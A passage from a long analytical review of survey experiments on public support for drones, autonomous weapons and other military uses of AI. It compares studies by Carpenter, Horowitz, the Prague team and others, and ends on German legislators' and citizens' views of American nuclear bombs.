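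*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020) reports three experiments based on Walsh and Schulzke's design. The experiments led respondents to believe that the weather, not strategy, had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. Since the weather is unrelated to the enemy's strength or the mission's importance, the choice of weapon no longer gave respondents a reason to revise their beliefs about either. Support for the attack did not differ between drones and troops.

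This finding is strong evidence against the prediction, and it comes partly from a researcher whose earlier work had supported it. If people valued drones mainly because drones spare soldiers, they should still have preferred them when the weather determined the choice.

However, the weather story could have changed more than people's inferences about the enemy. Voters may resent a government that sends troops when drones are available, because it has exposed soldiers to unnecessary danger. They have less reason to blame a government that sends troops because drones can't fly. The weather story may therefore have removed part of the casualty effect along with the misleading clue.

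The original experiments may be the better guide to how people would react to an announcement of drone strikes, even if McDonald and Walsh are right about why they react that way. In real wars, leaders do choose weapons for strategic reasons, and the public will draw conclusions from the choice.

### What the troops on the ground wanted

On many battlefields, soldiers are still present and need aircraft to protect them, although civilians who read about a drone strike usually picture a machine taking a soldier's place. In 2014, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald began studying the people who direct air strikes for American ground forces. They report in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, that they conducted about 500 surveys and interviews with controllers and observers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. In a survey experiment described there, these specialists said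 whether they would prefer crewed or uncrewed aircraft in various scenarios.

The troops Schneider and Macdonald surveyed tended to prefer crewed aircraft for close air support (strikes near friendly troops), according to CNAS's reply, *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018). Schneider and Macdonald concluded that many soldiers don't trust drones and that better technology alone would not change this. The reply acknowledged that drones had important limitations but predicted that troops would learn to trust them.

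Other critics doubted that the distrust was very strong. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, described the finding as "some measure of hesitation". Another response in War on the Rocks cited Air Force data showing that controllers had often chosen Predator and Reaper drones in combat, even when other aircraft were available. The data suggest that controllers were willing to use drones, but are compatible with a preference for crewed aircraft in the most dangerous moments. A controller may choose a drone for most strikes because it can stay overhead for hours, but still want a pilot nearby when the enemy is close.

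The survey is more than a decade old, and today's controllers may feel differently. Its main lesson, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is that the wish to protect soldiers can be a reason to oppose a machine as well as to prefer one. A drone keeps its own pilot safe, but troops on the ground depend on how well it performs.

### One attack and a long war

Drones alone seem unlikely to persuade Americans to start a war they would otherwise firmly oppose. Even taken at face value, the effect Walsh and Schulzke found would change the majority view only where opinion was already fairly divided, and the weather experiments suggest that much of the effect comes from what people infer about the mission. Leaders may not need drones to win public support anyway, since more than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although it plainly required ground troops.

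But all of these experiments asked about a proposed attack, before any soldiers had died in it, so they didn't test Mueller's theory, which is about how support changes as losses accumulate. If machines kept the casualties of a long war to 1,000 instead of 10,000, his formula would put support 15 points higher, about twice the advantage that drones had over troops in the conjoint. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler would expect a smaller benefit, because they argue that people could still turn against a war with few casualties if they thought their side was losing.

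## Does support for autonomous weapons rise when they protect soldiers or when the enemy has them?

Walsh and Schulzke's drones all had human pilots, so their experiments can't show whether people would let a machine choose its own targets to spare soldiers. Charli Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), published in Duck of Minerva, reports a May 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on traits such as age, party and military status. It found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, 26% favored them and 18% weren't sure. Nearly 40% of respondents were strongly opposed, while only 10% were strongly in favor.

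Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter randomly varied whether respondents to her survey read that phrase or "fully autonomous weapons". According to a university press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the wording made no significant difference. With about 500 people per version, she could have missed a difference in opposition of five or six points, but the label clearly didn't cause most of the opposition.

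The release also reports that 73% of active-duty troops opposed the weapons, more than any other group. Fewer than 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a sample matched to the population would include fewer than ten such troops. The 63% opposition among veterans is better evidence, though that group is also small.

### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

A coalition of non-governmental organizations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a month before the survey, and 53% of Carpenter's respondents supported it. No treaty specifically banned autonomous weapons, but the Martens Clause says that even in such cases people remain under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners therefore argued that widespread revulsion counted against the weapons in law.

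At United Nations talks in 2014, opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons argued that public opinion was too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard, and that it might reflect self-interest or hype rather than morality, as Carpenter recounts in Good Authority. Lawyers also disagree about what the Martens Clause requires. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that general principles of international law still apply where treaties are silent. But Rosendorf and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Aversion* that appeals to the public conscience have driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons, so polls can matter politically even if their legal weight is doubtful.

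The campaign later commissioned its own polls from the research company Ipsos. In December 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports a 2020 poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, in which opposition reached 76% in Sweden and 73% in Turkey. In ten of those countries, respondents were richer and better connected to the internet than the general population. These polls show that opposition is common in many countries, but objecting required no sacrifice from respondents.

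Carpenter had tried to answer the charge of self-interest by asking respondents to explain their views in their own words. Most supporters wanted to protect American troops or national security, and almost none thought machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One opponent wrote, "Sometimes in war it is better to lose ground but save one's soul." Other opponents worried about hacking or malfunctions.

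That respondent was prepared to accept a military loss, at least in principle. The survey couldn't show how many other opponents of the weapons would do the same, because its questions didn't mention any disadvantage to refusing them.

### What Horowitz added to the question

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, studied that problem. He presented his results to the United Nations weapons talks in April 2015, according to CNAS's *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), and published them in the journal Research & Politics in 2016. He surveyed a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a representative cross-section. In the group that answered a question much like Carpenter's with no added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

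Other groups read versions of the question that gave reasons for having the weapons, such as protecting American troops from attack. Horowitz also told some people that the weapons worked better than the alternatives and others that they did not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, either because they protected troops or because they worked better. In a later lecture, described in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said people were also more supportive when told that other nations were developing them.

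Scholars describe the size of the shift differently. Rosendorf and colleagues write that opposition weakened "substantially" when the weapons had greater military utility, whereas Carpenter, in a reply on Duck of Minerva, called respondents who had read the favorable versions "somewhat less averse". She added that 50% remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective. If that figure is comparable with the 48% in the baseline group, the new supporters must have come from people who had been unsure, with about as many people opposed as before. That would be a much smaller change than Horowitz described in his lecture, when he said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology.

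### Leading questions or realistic ones?

Carpenter objected mainly that Horowitz had tested only hypotheticals favorable to the weapons. Respondents in her own survey had volunteered many reasons to oppose them, including civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war, but he used none of these as an experimental condition. She compared his design to polls on drone strikes. Sarah Kreps had found that those polls overstated support because their questions assumed the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when Kreps removed those assumptions, and fell further when people could consider civilian casualties.

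She also argued that the study measured when people would set aside their moral concerns for practical reasons after an expert invited them to, rather than measuring conscience. She compared this to the "ticking time bomb" question about torture, in which respondents must assume that torture will work. Some people change their answers, but she cited research showing that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even in scenarios designed to favor it. She therefore thought it better to ask a neutral question and then ask respondents for their reasons.

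One of Carpenter's examples was wrong. She wrote that Press, Sagan and Valentino hadn't measured how civilian deaths affected support for a nuclear strike, but a reader pointed out under her post that they had. In one version of their Al Qaeda story, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional strike but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. In that version, 39% preferred the nuclear strike, compared with about half when the death tolls were equal. Adding a serious moral drawback therefore lowered support by around ten points, as Carpenter would expect, but most of the support remained.

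In a guest post on the same blog, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how the arguments that politicians and activists are likely to make would affect opposition. He had left out conditions in which autonomous weapons were worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them, and he expected unfavorable information to increase opposition further. He thought it more informative to test whether favorable information would reduce it. If opposition hadn't changed, he wrote, that would have been especially strong evidence of its depth.

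He also doubted that any question could be neutral. Few Americans had thought about autonomous weapons, so many answers might be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions that people make up on the spot. Someone who dislikes all weapons would count as an opponent of autonomous ones, even if they had no particular objection to autonomy. People may also struggle to put moral intuitions into words, so their written reasons may not fully explain their answers.

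Horowitz questioned Carpenter's distinction between morality and expedience in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply. He argued that weighing costs and benefits can be a way of making a moral judgment, unless the Martens Clause forbids people to consider consequences. This objection weakens Carpenter's reading of the written answers, in which she counted protecting American troops as self-interest. Research on nuclear strikes suggests that some people consider it a moral duty to put their own soldiers first. Carpenter's evidence that opponents cared more about foreign civilians is sound, but it doesn't show that only opponents were making moral judgments.

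The unprompted question better measures what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them, so it suits peacetime debates about a treaty, when no soldiers are in danger. It can't measure how firm the opposition is. Horowitz's versions are better evidence of how people might respond if a government asked for the weapons during a war, but they show the effect of one side's arguments when nobody disputes them. His results therefore give more support to his cautious claim that opposition depends on context than to his later remark that moral qualms disappear.

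Carpenter commented under Horowitz's post that she did not object to survey experiments as such. Her later study with Montgomery found that a moral prompt lowered support for bombing the Iranian city. Prompts can evidently push opinion either way, and neither Carpenter nor Horowitz gave the same respondents the best arguments both for and against autonomous weapons.

### Would a remote-controlled drone do?

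When Horowitz presented his results at the United Nations, the philosopher Peter Asaro, who opposes autonomous weapons, argued in his *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (2015) that Horowitz had conflated people's wish to protect troops with their opinion of autonomous weapons. Another survey, by the Open Roboethics initiative, also asked about remote-controlled weapons. Its respondents' strongest reason for supporting autonomous weapons was to save their own soldiers, and the main reason for rejecting them was that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

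Random assignment can show that protecting troops raises support, and Asaro's criticism doesn't undermine that finding. It does limit what we can conclude about autonomy, because a remote-controlled drone also keeps its operator out of danger. Someone who supports an autonomous weapon because it saves soldiers may be comparing it with infantry, and might prefer a remote-controlled drone if one were available.

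Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a United Nations-mandated operation against insurgents. Respondents showed a substantial aversion to the autonomous drone, but it weakened quickly when that drone was less likely to hit the wrong target. Neither drone carried a crew, so protecting soldiers gave respondents little reason to choose the autonomous one. The argument that autonomy saves soldiers' lives would be stronger if jamming cut the link to the pilot or if human operators were too slow to stop an attack on troops, but a survey would have to describe those conditions to respondents.

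### When other countries build them

Meanwhile, polls had begun to ask what Americans would want if other countries developed the technology. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018 about developing AI for warfare. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked 3,128 adults about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The table shows the Brookings results and the Gallup results from Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

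| Poll and question | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, develop AI for warfare | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| 2018, if adversaries already are | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 2025, develop AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| 2025, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by about 15 points in both polls, which were almost seven years apart. In 2025 the increase was mostly in strong support, which rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The share who supported the weapons only somewhat barely changed, from 27% to 28%. Some people in this group may have become strong supporters while former opponents replaced them.

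The polls seem to have asked the same people both questions, so they were not experiments. Some respondents may have changed their answers because the follow-up question implied that the new fact should matter. In *AI on the Battlefield*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) avoided this problem by experimentally varying what people read about other countries in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them.

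Support also rose when people learned that allies were building autonomous weapons. DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. This explains the effect of rivals' weapons well, but people have little reason to feel threatened by an ally's. News that an ally is building them may instead make the weapons seem respectable or effective, or make people worry about falling behind. These reactions may also explain some of the effect of rivals' weapons, so that effect can't be attributed to fear alone.

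Other findings do suggest that perceived threat matters. In the same survey, people who perceived more competition from other countries were more supportive, as were those with favorable views of militarism, American hegemony and AI in general. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers suggest that some respondents think their own country can't go without dangerous technology. These are correlations, and a generally hawkish person may both distrust Russia and like new weapons.

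DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People apparently see building the weapons as compatible with restricting them. They may want their country to keep up as long as others are free to build, and also want an agreement that binds everyone. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% favored working for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to monitor and enforce it. Rival programs may therefore weaken support for giving up the weapons unilaterally but not for a verified ban.

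### When the enemy uses them, or is winning

These questions about other countries all concern developing the weapons, not using them. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked 1,976 Americans about both in February. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy its own. Many of those who moved toward support in the Gallup poll may likewise have wanted the weapons for deterrence or defense rather than for attack.

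No published experiment appears to separate the effect of an enemy using autonomous weapons from the effect of an enemy developing them. In his lecture, Horowitz spoke of telling people that adversaries were "developing and deploying" the technology, which combines the two. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a four-country experiment published in 2026, varied the type of enemy and found no significant effect. Its purpose was partly to check whether earlier American experiments had inflated approval by making the targets terrorists, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an enemy that used autonomous weapons first.

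Support for autonomous weapons could rise more if the enemy used them than if it only developed them. Revenge was a common reason for wanting reprisals during the Blitz, and development alone gives people nothing to avenge. People who had favored restraint as part of a mutual bargain might also consider the bargain broken. But enemy use could deepen opposition by showing people what the weapons do to their victims, just as vivid descriptions of a nuclear attack lower support for one.

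Researchers have not directly tested the prospect of losing without autonomous weapons either. Horowitz's respondents read that the weapons were more effective, but an army can use a more effective weapon in a war it is already winning. A researcher could separate the effect of losing from the effect of the enemy having the weapons by writing six versions of one story. The enemy would have no autonomous weapons, have them in reserve or already be using them, and respondents' own side would be either winning or losing with its existing weapons. Everyone would then say whether they approved of using autonomous weapons in a particular attack. If approval rose only in the losing versions, that would suggest military need, but if it rose whenever the enemy was already using the weapons, even among respondents whose side was winning, that would look more like retaliation.

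The closest historical evidence on how people respond to the prospect of defeat is the Korean War poll of August 1950, in which most Americans opposed using the atom bomb even though they might lose the war. An autonomous drone would be much less likely than an atom bomb to provoke nuclear retaliation, so opposition to it might weaken sooner.

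## Which uses of military AI do people resist, and why?

Some people stop opposing autonomous weapons if the weapons would protect soldiers or if rivals are building them. Ordinary polls can't distinguish these people from those who object on principle, so we can't tell from the 55% opposition in Carpenter's 2013 survey how many people would still object if the technology improved.

### Moral objections can depend on results

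In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of an attitude toward a weapon depends separately on whether a person holds it as a moral conviction and on whether it concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. A moral objection can therefore be conditional. Someone may be morally certain that autonomous weapons are wrong because they would kill too many civilians, but that objection should weaken if the weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

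Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of reasoning. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, a working paper on the same theory, gave names to four types, which seem to fit the distinctions like this (the example statements are invented):

| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with what the weapon is |
|---|---|---|
| Strong moral conviction | Moral outcome: "It will kill civilians by mistake." | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill." |
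| Little moral conviction | Operational outcome: "It won't work well enough." | Technology skeptic: "I don't like machines like that." |

Only opposition based on moral instinct is clearly principled. Opposition based on skepticism about technology also doesn't depend on battlefield results, but it might fade as people get used to the machines.

Horowitz and Maxey checked these categories with two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had varied reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Widespread moral conviction is weaker evidence of a lasting norm than it first appears, because if much of it is about civilian deaths, a government could win people over by showing that its weapons make fewer mistakes.

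### A drone that makes fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion*, a 2023 study in which 999 Americans chose between two drones, tested what would happen if a government could show that. Respondents read about a multinational force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous drone, whose computer program would choose it. All respondents were told that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

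About 200 people read each of five versions. The table shows how many preferred the autonomous drone. The study reports the 7% directly, and the other percentages are calculated from its odds ratios.

| What the story added | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 7% |
| Both drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians | about 13% |
| The same, and officers would answer for unlawful deaths | about the same |
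| The remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to misidentify civilians | about 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone was much more likely to do so | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone by almost 50 points. Most respondents seem to have used human control as a tie-breaker. Nearly all insisted on a human pilot when the drones were equally accurate, but most gave up the pilot when keeping one meant a greater risk to civilians.

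But roughly a third still chose the remote-controlled drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians. Widening the accuracy gap persuaded few of them, if any, since the last five-point rise could be due to chance. This is consistent with a minority whom no error rate would sway. Principled opposition in this sample is probably no higher than a third, because some of these people may not have believed the figures. The 61% is also a poor guide to how many people would approve of an autonomous strike, because respondents who wanted no strike at all still had to choose a drone.

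Pessimism about the technology explains part of the resistance in the group that read nothing more. The researchers gave the same story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentification. Their average estimates were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But pessimism can't explain all of the aversion, because people who thought the two drones were equally accurate still tended to choose the remote-controlled one. Most respondents in the main experiment did the same when they were told this.

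### What opponents say and what changes their minds

Most people in the 7% group who chose the remote-controlled drone said they did so because it had a lower risk of error. Respondents in earlier surveys gave different reasons. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Most opponents who commented in Carpenter's survey also gave moral reasons, although Good Authority reports that some feared a future tyrannical government would use the weapons against Americans, and a very small number feared a robot uprising.

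The Prague researchers had just told their respondents that a drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, which probably made them think of errors. Carpenter's question gave no such prompt. Random assignment makes the experiment better evidence of what would change people's minds than either set of comments, and it leaves little doubt that error rates matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence that they matter more than responsibility or dignity, because the researchers varied the error rates over several levels, covered responsibility in a single added passage, and never varied dignity at random.

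The passage on responsibility addressed what philosophers call the responsibility gap. If a machine makes a decision that nobody could foresee, punishing a person for it may be unfair and punishing the machine pointless. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, though with these group sizes the experiment could have missed an effect of about six points. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred. Many people apparently agree with campaigners that the gap exists but don't see it as a reason to reject the weapon.

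Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, because a machine does not understand what it means to take a life. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of their respondents whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than other methods. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. That link is partly built into the measure, since saying that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as opposing autonomous weapons. On balance, respondents also set such concerns aside when the autonomous drone was even modestly more accurate.

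In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, but 41% thought that killing by computer program was less ethical. Many people evidently have a moral objection to autonomous killing that they wouldn't express in terms of the victim's dignity. One respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and others pointed out that computers have no compassion. These answers are close to the moral instinct that Horowitz and Maxey describe.

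### Does it matter who the target is?

The choice of insurgents as targets may not have affected how readily respondents accepted the autonomous drone. In *Mind over Metal*, a 2026 experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The experiment also varied the risk of hitting the wrong target. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about this risk, although overall support was higher in China, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary by the Prague researchers' center.

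This makes it less likely that the American findings came from an especially hated target or a distinctly American view of technology. It also supports the view that much opposition is conditional, because the researchers registered the study before collecting data and found the effect of risk in countries with very different military roles.

People may care how a story portrays the individuals who will die, even if it makes little difference to them whether the enemy is a terrorist group or a state. Critics say that autonomous weapons make killing easier by reducing people to data. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) distinguishes animalistic dehumanization, which likens people to animals and arouses contempt or disgust, from mechanistic dehumanization, which treats them as objects and produces indifference. He and his coauthors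 have run an experiment with Americans and Israelis that varies how words or pictures present the target, and whether an operator or a machine decides to strike.

When Lushenko described the experiment in November 2025, he reported no results but predicted that pictures making targets look like objects would affect support more than words likening them to animals. His team's earlier experiments give some reason for caution about the wider theory, because changing a target's skin color, location, race, sex or gender role did not raise support for American drone strikes. Support was highest among respondents who read none of these details, and Lushenko suggests that knowing more about a target may make people less willing to kill. If so, a government would win more support by saying little about the people it attacks than by vilifying them.

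### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The drone experiments cover only who pulls the trigger, but armies also use AI for many other tasks. Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries to rate six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved killing and three did not, and within each set, the AI's control increased from one use to the next. The nine-country averages are calculated from the national figures in the study's appendix.

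| Use of AI | Nine countries | Britain | Germany | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifying potential targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
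| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

The autonomous lethal system ranked last in every country, including France, Italy, Spain, Finland and China, which the table leaves out. It scored below the midpoint only in Britain. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Britons were also the least willing of four nations to use nuclear weapons in the study by Dill and colleagues, though two surveys are too few to establish that they are generally more restrained.

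People minded autonomy much more when it involved killing. For non-lethal uses, ratings fell by only 0.17 of a point between the satellite analysis and the drones that jam communications by themselves. For lethal uses, they fell by 0.54 between identifying targets and destroying them automatically. The comparison is rough because the survey used only one example for each combination of lethality and human control. Respondents may have liked the evacuation system, for instance, because it saves lives rather than because a person can overrule it.

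The averages probably overstate approval somewhat. About a fifth of the 9,000 respondents gave no rating for the autonomous lethal system. The share was about a third in France but only a tenth in China and Taiwan. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to skip all six uses, so the ratings in the table leave out some of the people most likely to object. The survey also left out several countries with recent experience of war, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

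### A popular principle with little influence

Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition by asking how strongly people agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Respondents agreed strongly. On a 7-point scale, Americans averaged 6.05 for the first statement and Britons 6.13.

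People with more principled opposition were not noticeably warier of military AI in general. The researchers compared people who differed by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, on one attitude while holding their other measured attitudes constant. Those with more principled opposition rated the six uses together only 0.02 of a point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw greater benefits in AI rated the uses 0.63 of a point higher, and more hawkish people rated them 0.23 higher.

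Principled opposition had a clearer link with the autonomous lethal system, with a difference of 0.17 points. For the non-lethal uses, the link was very slightly positive. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the objection is real but narrow, because people who don't want a machine to decide whom to kill see no reason to stop it from reading satellite images. This position is coherent, so the weak overall link is not evidence that people are indifferent to human control.

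Even for the autonomous system, 0.17 of a point is small, and the general belief that AI is beneficial made more than four times as much difference. The item's wording may partly explain this. It described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, and many people who would object to a machine that hunts individuals through a town may accept one that guards a base. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have shown a stronger link. It would probably have received lower ratings too, so the finding that most countries were above the midpoint doesn't show that people accept autonomous weapons in general.

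The way people fill in questionnaires may also have hidden part of the link between principled opposition and support. On nearly all the questions, higher numbers meant more agreement or approval. A person who habitually picks high numbers would therefore seem to have strong principles, great hopes for AI, great fears of it and a liking for military AI. This habit would weaken any negative link, and might help explain the odd finding that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive. The researchers removed respondents who rushed through whole blocks of questions giving identical answers, but that wouldn't catch people with a milder tendency to pick high numbers.

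Still, Americans' answers about principle and application are hard to reconcile. They agreed almost as strongly as the scale allowed that machines should never make such decisions without human control, then gave a system that kills "without human intervention" an average rating slightly above the midpoint. Some may have thought, as many diplomats do, that commanders still control a system if they decide where and when to switch it on. Others may have endorsed the principle without thinking about what it ruled out. Similarly, Carpenter and Montgomery found respondents who called attacks on civilians wrong and then chose to bomb a city.

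### Who gets the blame when civilians die?

An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill civilians by mistake, and public reactions may then depend on whom people hold responsible. PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* describes an experiment, published in 2022, in which the Prague team examined how greater autonomy affects approval of strikes that kill civilians, judgments of whether such strikes are ethical, and blame for the deaths.

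Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the drone, the less people blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Interpersonal trust, the kind people usually place in each other rather than in tools, also fell. But autonomy hardly changed how reliable people thought the system was.

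The last result seems to conflict with *Algorithmic Aversion*, whose respondents expected the autonomous drone to make many more mistakes. This may be because they estimated the risk for both drones side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference. More importantly, both studies found resistance that concerns about accuracy do not fully explain. Zwald and colleagues found less trust in autonomous systems without a matching loss of faith in their reliability, and the Prague team found a preference for human pilots even when both drones were equally accurate. Better accuracy would probably remove much of the public's resistance, but not all of it.

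If people blame operators less, they may blame the machine more. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, studied how people assign blame to robots. In one scenario, an armed humanoid robot's machine guns went off during a raid on a terrorist compound and killed a teenage girl. Respondents blamed the robot more when it was described as more sophisticated, although the outcome was the same, according to a University of Essex press release, *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024). Even calling simple factory equipment "autonomous robots" instead of "machines" made people hold it more responsible.

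In *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, respondents read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed both humans and machines for violating norms, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Together, the three studies suggest that autonomy moves blame from the operator to the machine, even though nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Manufacturers and armed forces therefore have some reason to describe their weapons as highly intelligent after an accident, while campaigners have reason to keep attention on the people who built and deployed them. How much a government would gain is uncertain, because blame could also shift from a drone operator to the commander or politician who chose to use the weapon. The public's indifference to the responsibility gap may not last, because respondents in *Algorithmic Aversion* were choosing a weapon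 before anyone had died, when accountability was still abstract.

### Where delegation meets little resistance

People accept many military uses of AI as long as it doesn't make the final decision to kill. They have little objection to AI that studies images, plans routes or jams radios, even on its own. They are only slightly less comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which even Britons rated well above the midpoint. They mainly resist autonomous killing, most strongly when a human-controlled weapon would do the job just as well. Their resistance weakens sharply when the autonomous weapon is less likely to kill civilians, and probably also when it sounds defensive.

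Whether a human formally makes the decision may be a poor place to draw the line. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) finds that decision-support systems used for targeting, like autonomous weapons, affect the human role in targeting decisions. Jungherr and colleagues didn't specify in their question about air strikes how carefully anyone would check the targets, so respondents who approved might still object to an officer who accepts hundreds of suggestions a day.

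If people wouldn't object to a machine making most of the judgments in an attack as long as a person approved each strike, a government could delegate those judgments and avoid most of the public's resistance. It would have an especially strong incentive to do so early in a weapon's development, before it could show that the machine made fewer mistakes than a human operator.

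## Are politicians, officials and officers more restrained than the public?

Almost all respondents so far have been ordinary citizens, but in a war a president or prime minister would choose the weapon, with advice from a few ministers, officials and officers. If these leaders and advisers are more restrained than voters, surveys of the public overstate the danger. The political scientist Reid Pauly has studied policymakers for this reason. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of one of his talks, notes that recent research had cast doubt on Americans' commitment to nuclear restraint, but that "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons".

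Political scientists use the term "elites" for people who make or shape policy. To compare elites with ordinary citizens, they run paired surveys, which ask both groups the same questions. Researchers call the difference in answers the elite–public gap.

### Keeping the bomb without using it

In 2020 the polling company YouGov put identical questions to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, and to 2,020 German citizens. The questions concerned the 20 or so American nuclear bombs at Büchel air base. Onderco and Smetana (2021), in *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, asked respondents to imagine a war between NATO and Russia in the Baltic states and to judge four uses of the bombs:

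- an explosion over an unpopulated area, to stop a Russian invasion
- an attack on Russian troops, to gain a military advantage
- an explosion over an unpopulated area, in reply to a similar Russian one
- an attack on Kaliningrad, in reply to a Russian nuclear strike on NATO troops

The table shows some of the results. People who answered "don't know" make up the remainder.

| Statement about the American bombs | Members agreeing | Members disagreeing | Citizens agreeing | Citizens disagreeing |
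|---|---|---|---|---|
| They deter nuclear attacks on NATO countries | 57% | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| They should stay under any circumstances | 42% | 55% | 25% | 49% |
| They should go without any preconditions | 32% | 60% | 41% | 31% |
| NATO could answer a Russian demonstration explosion with its own | 13% | 71% | 18% | 54% |
| Average for the four uses | 7% | 77% | 14% | 58% |

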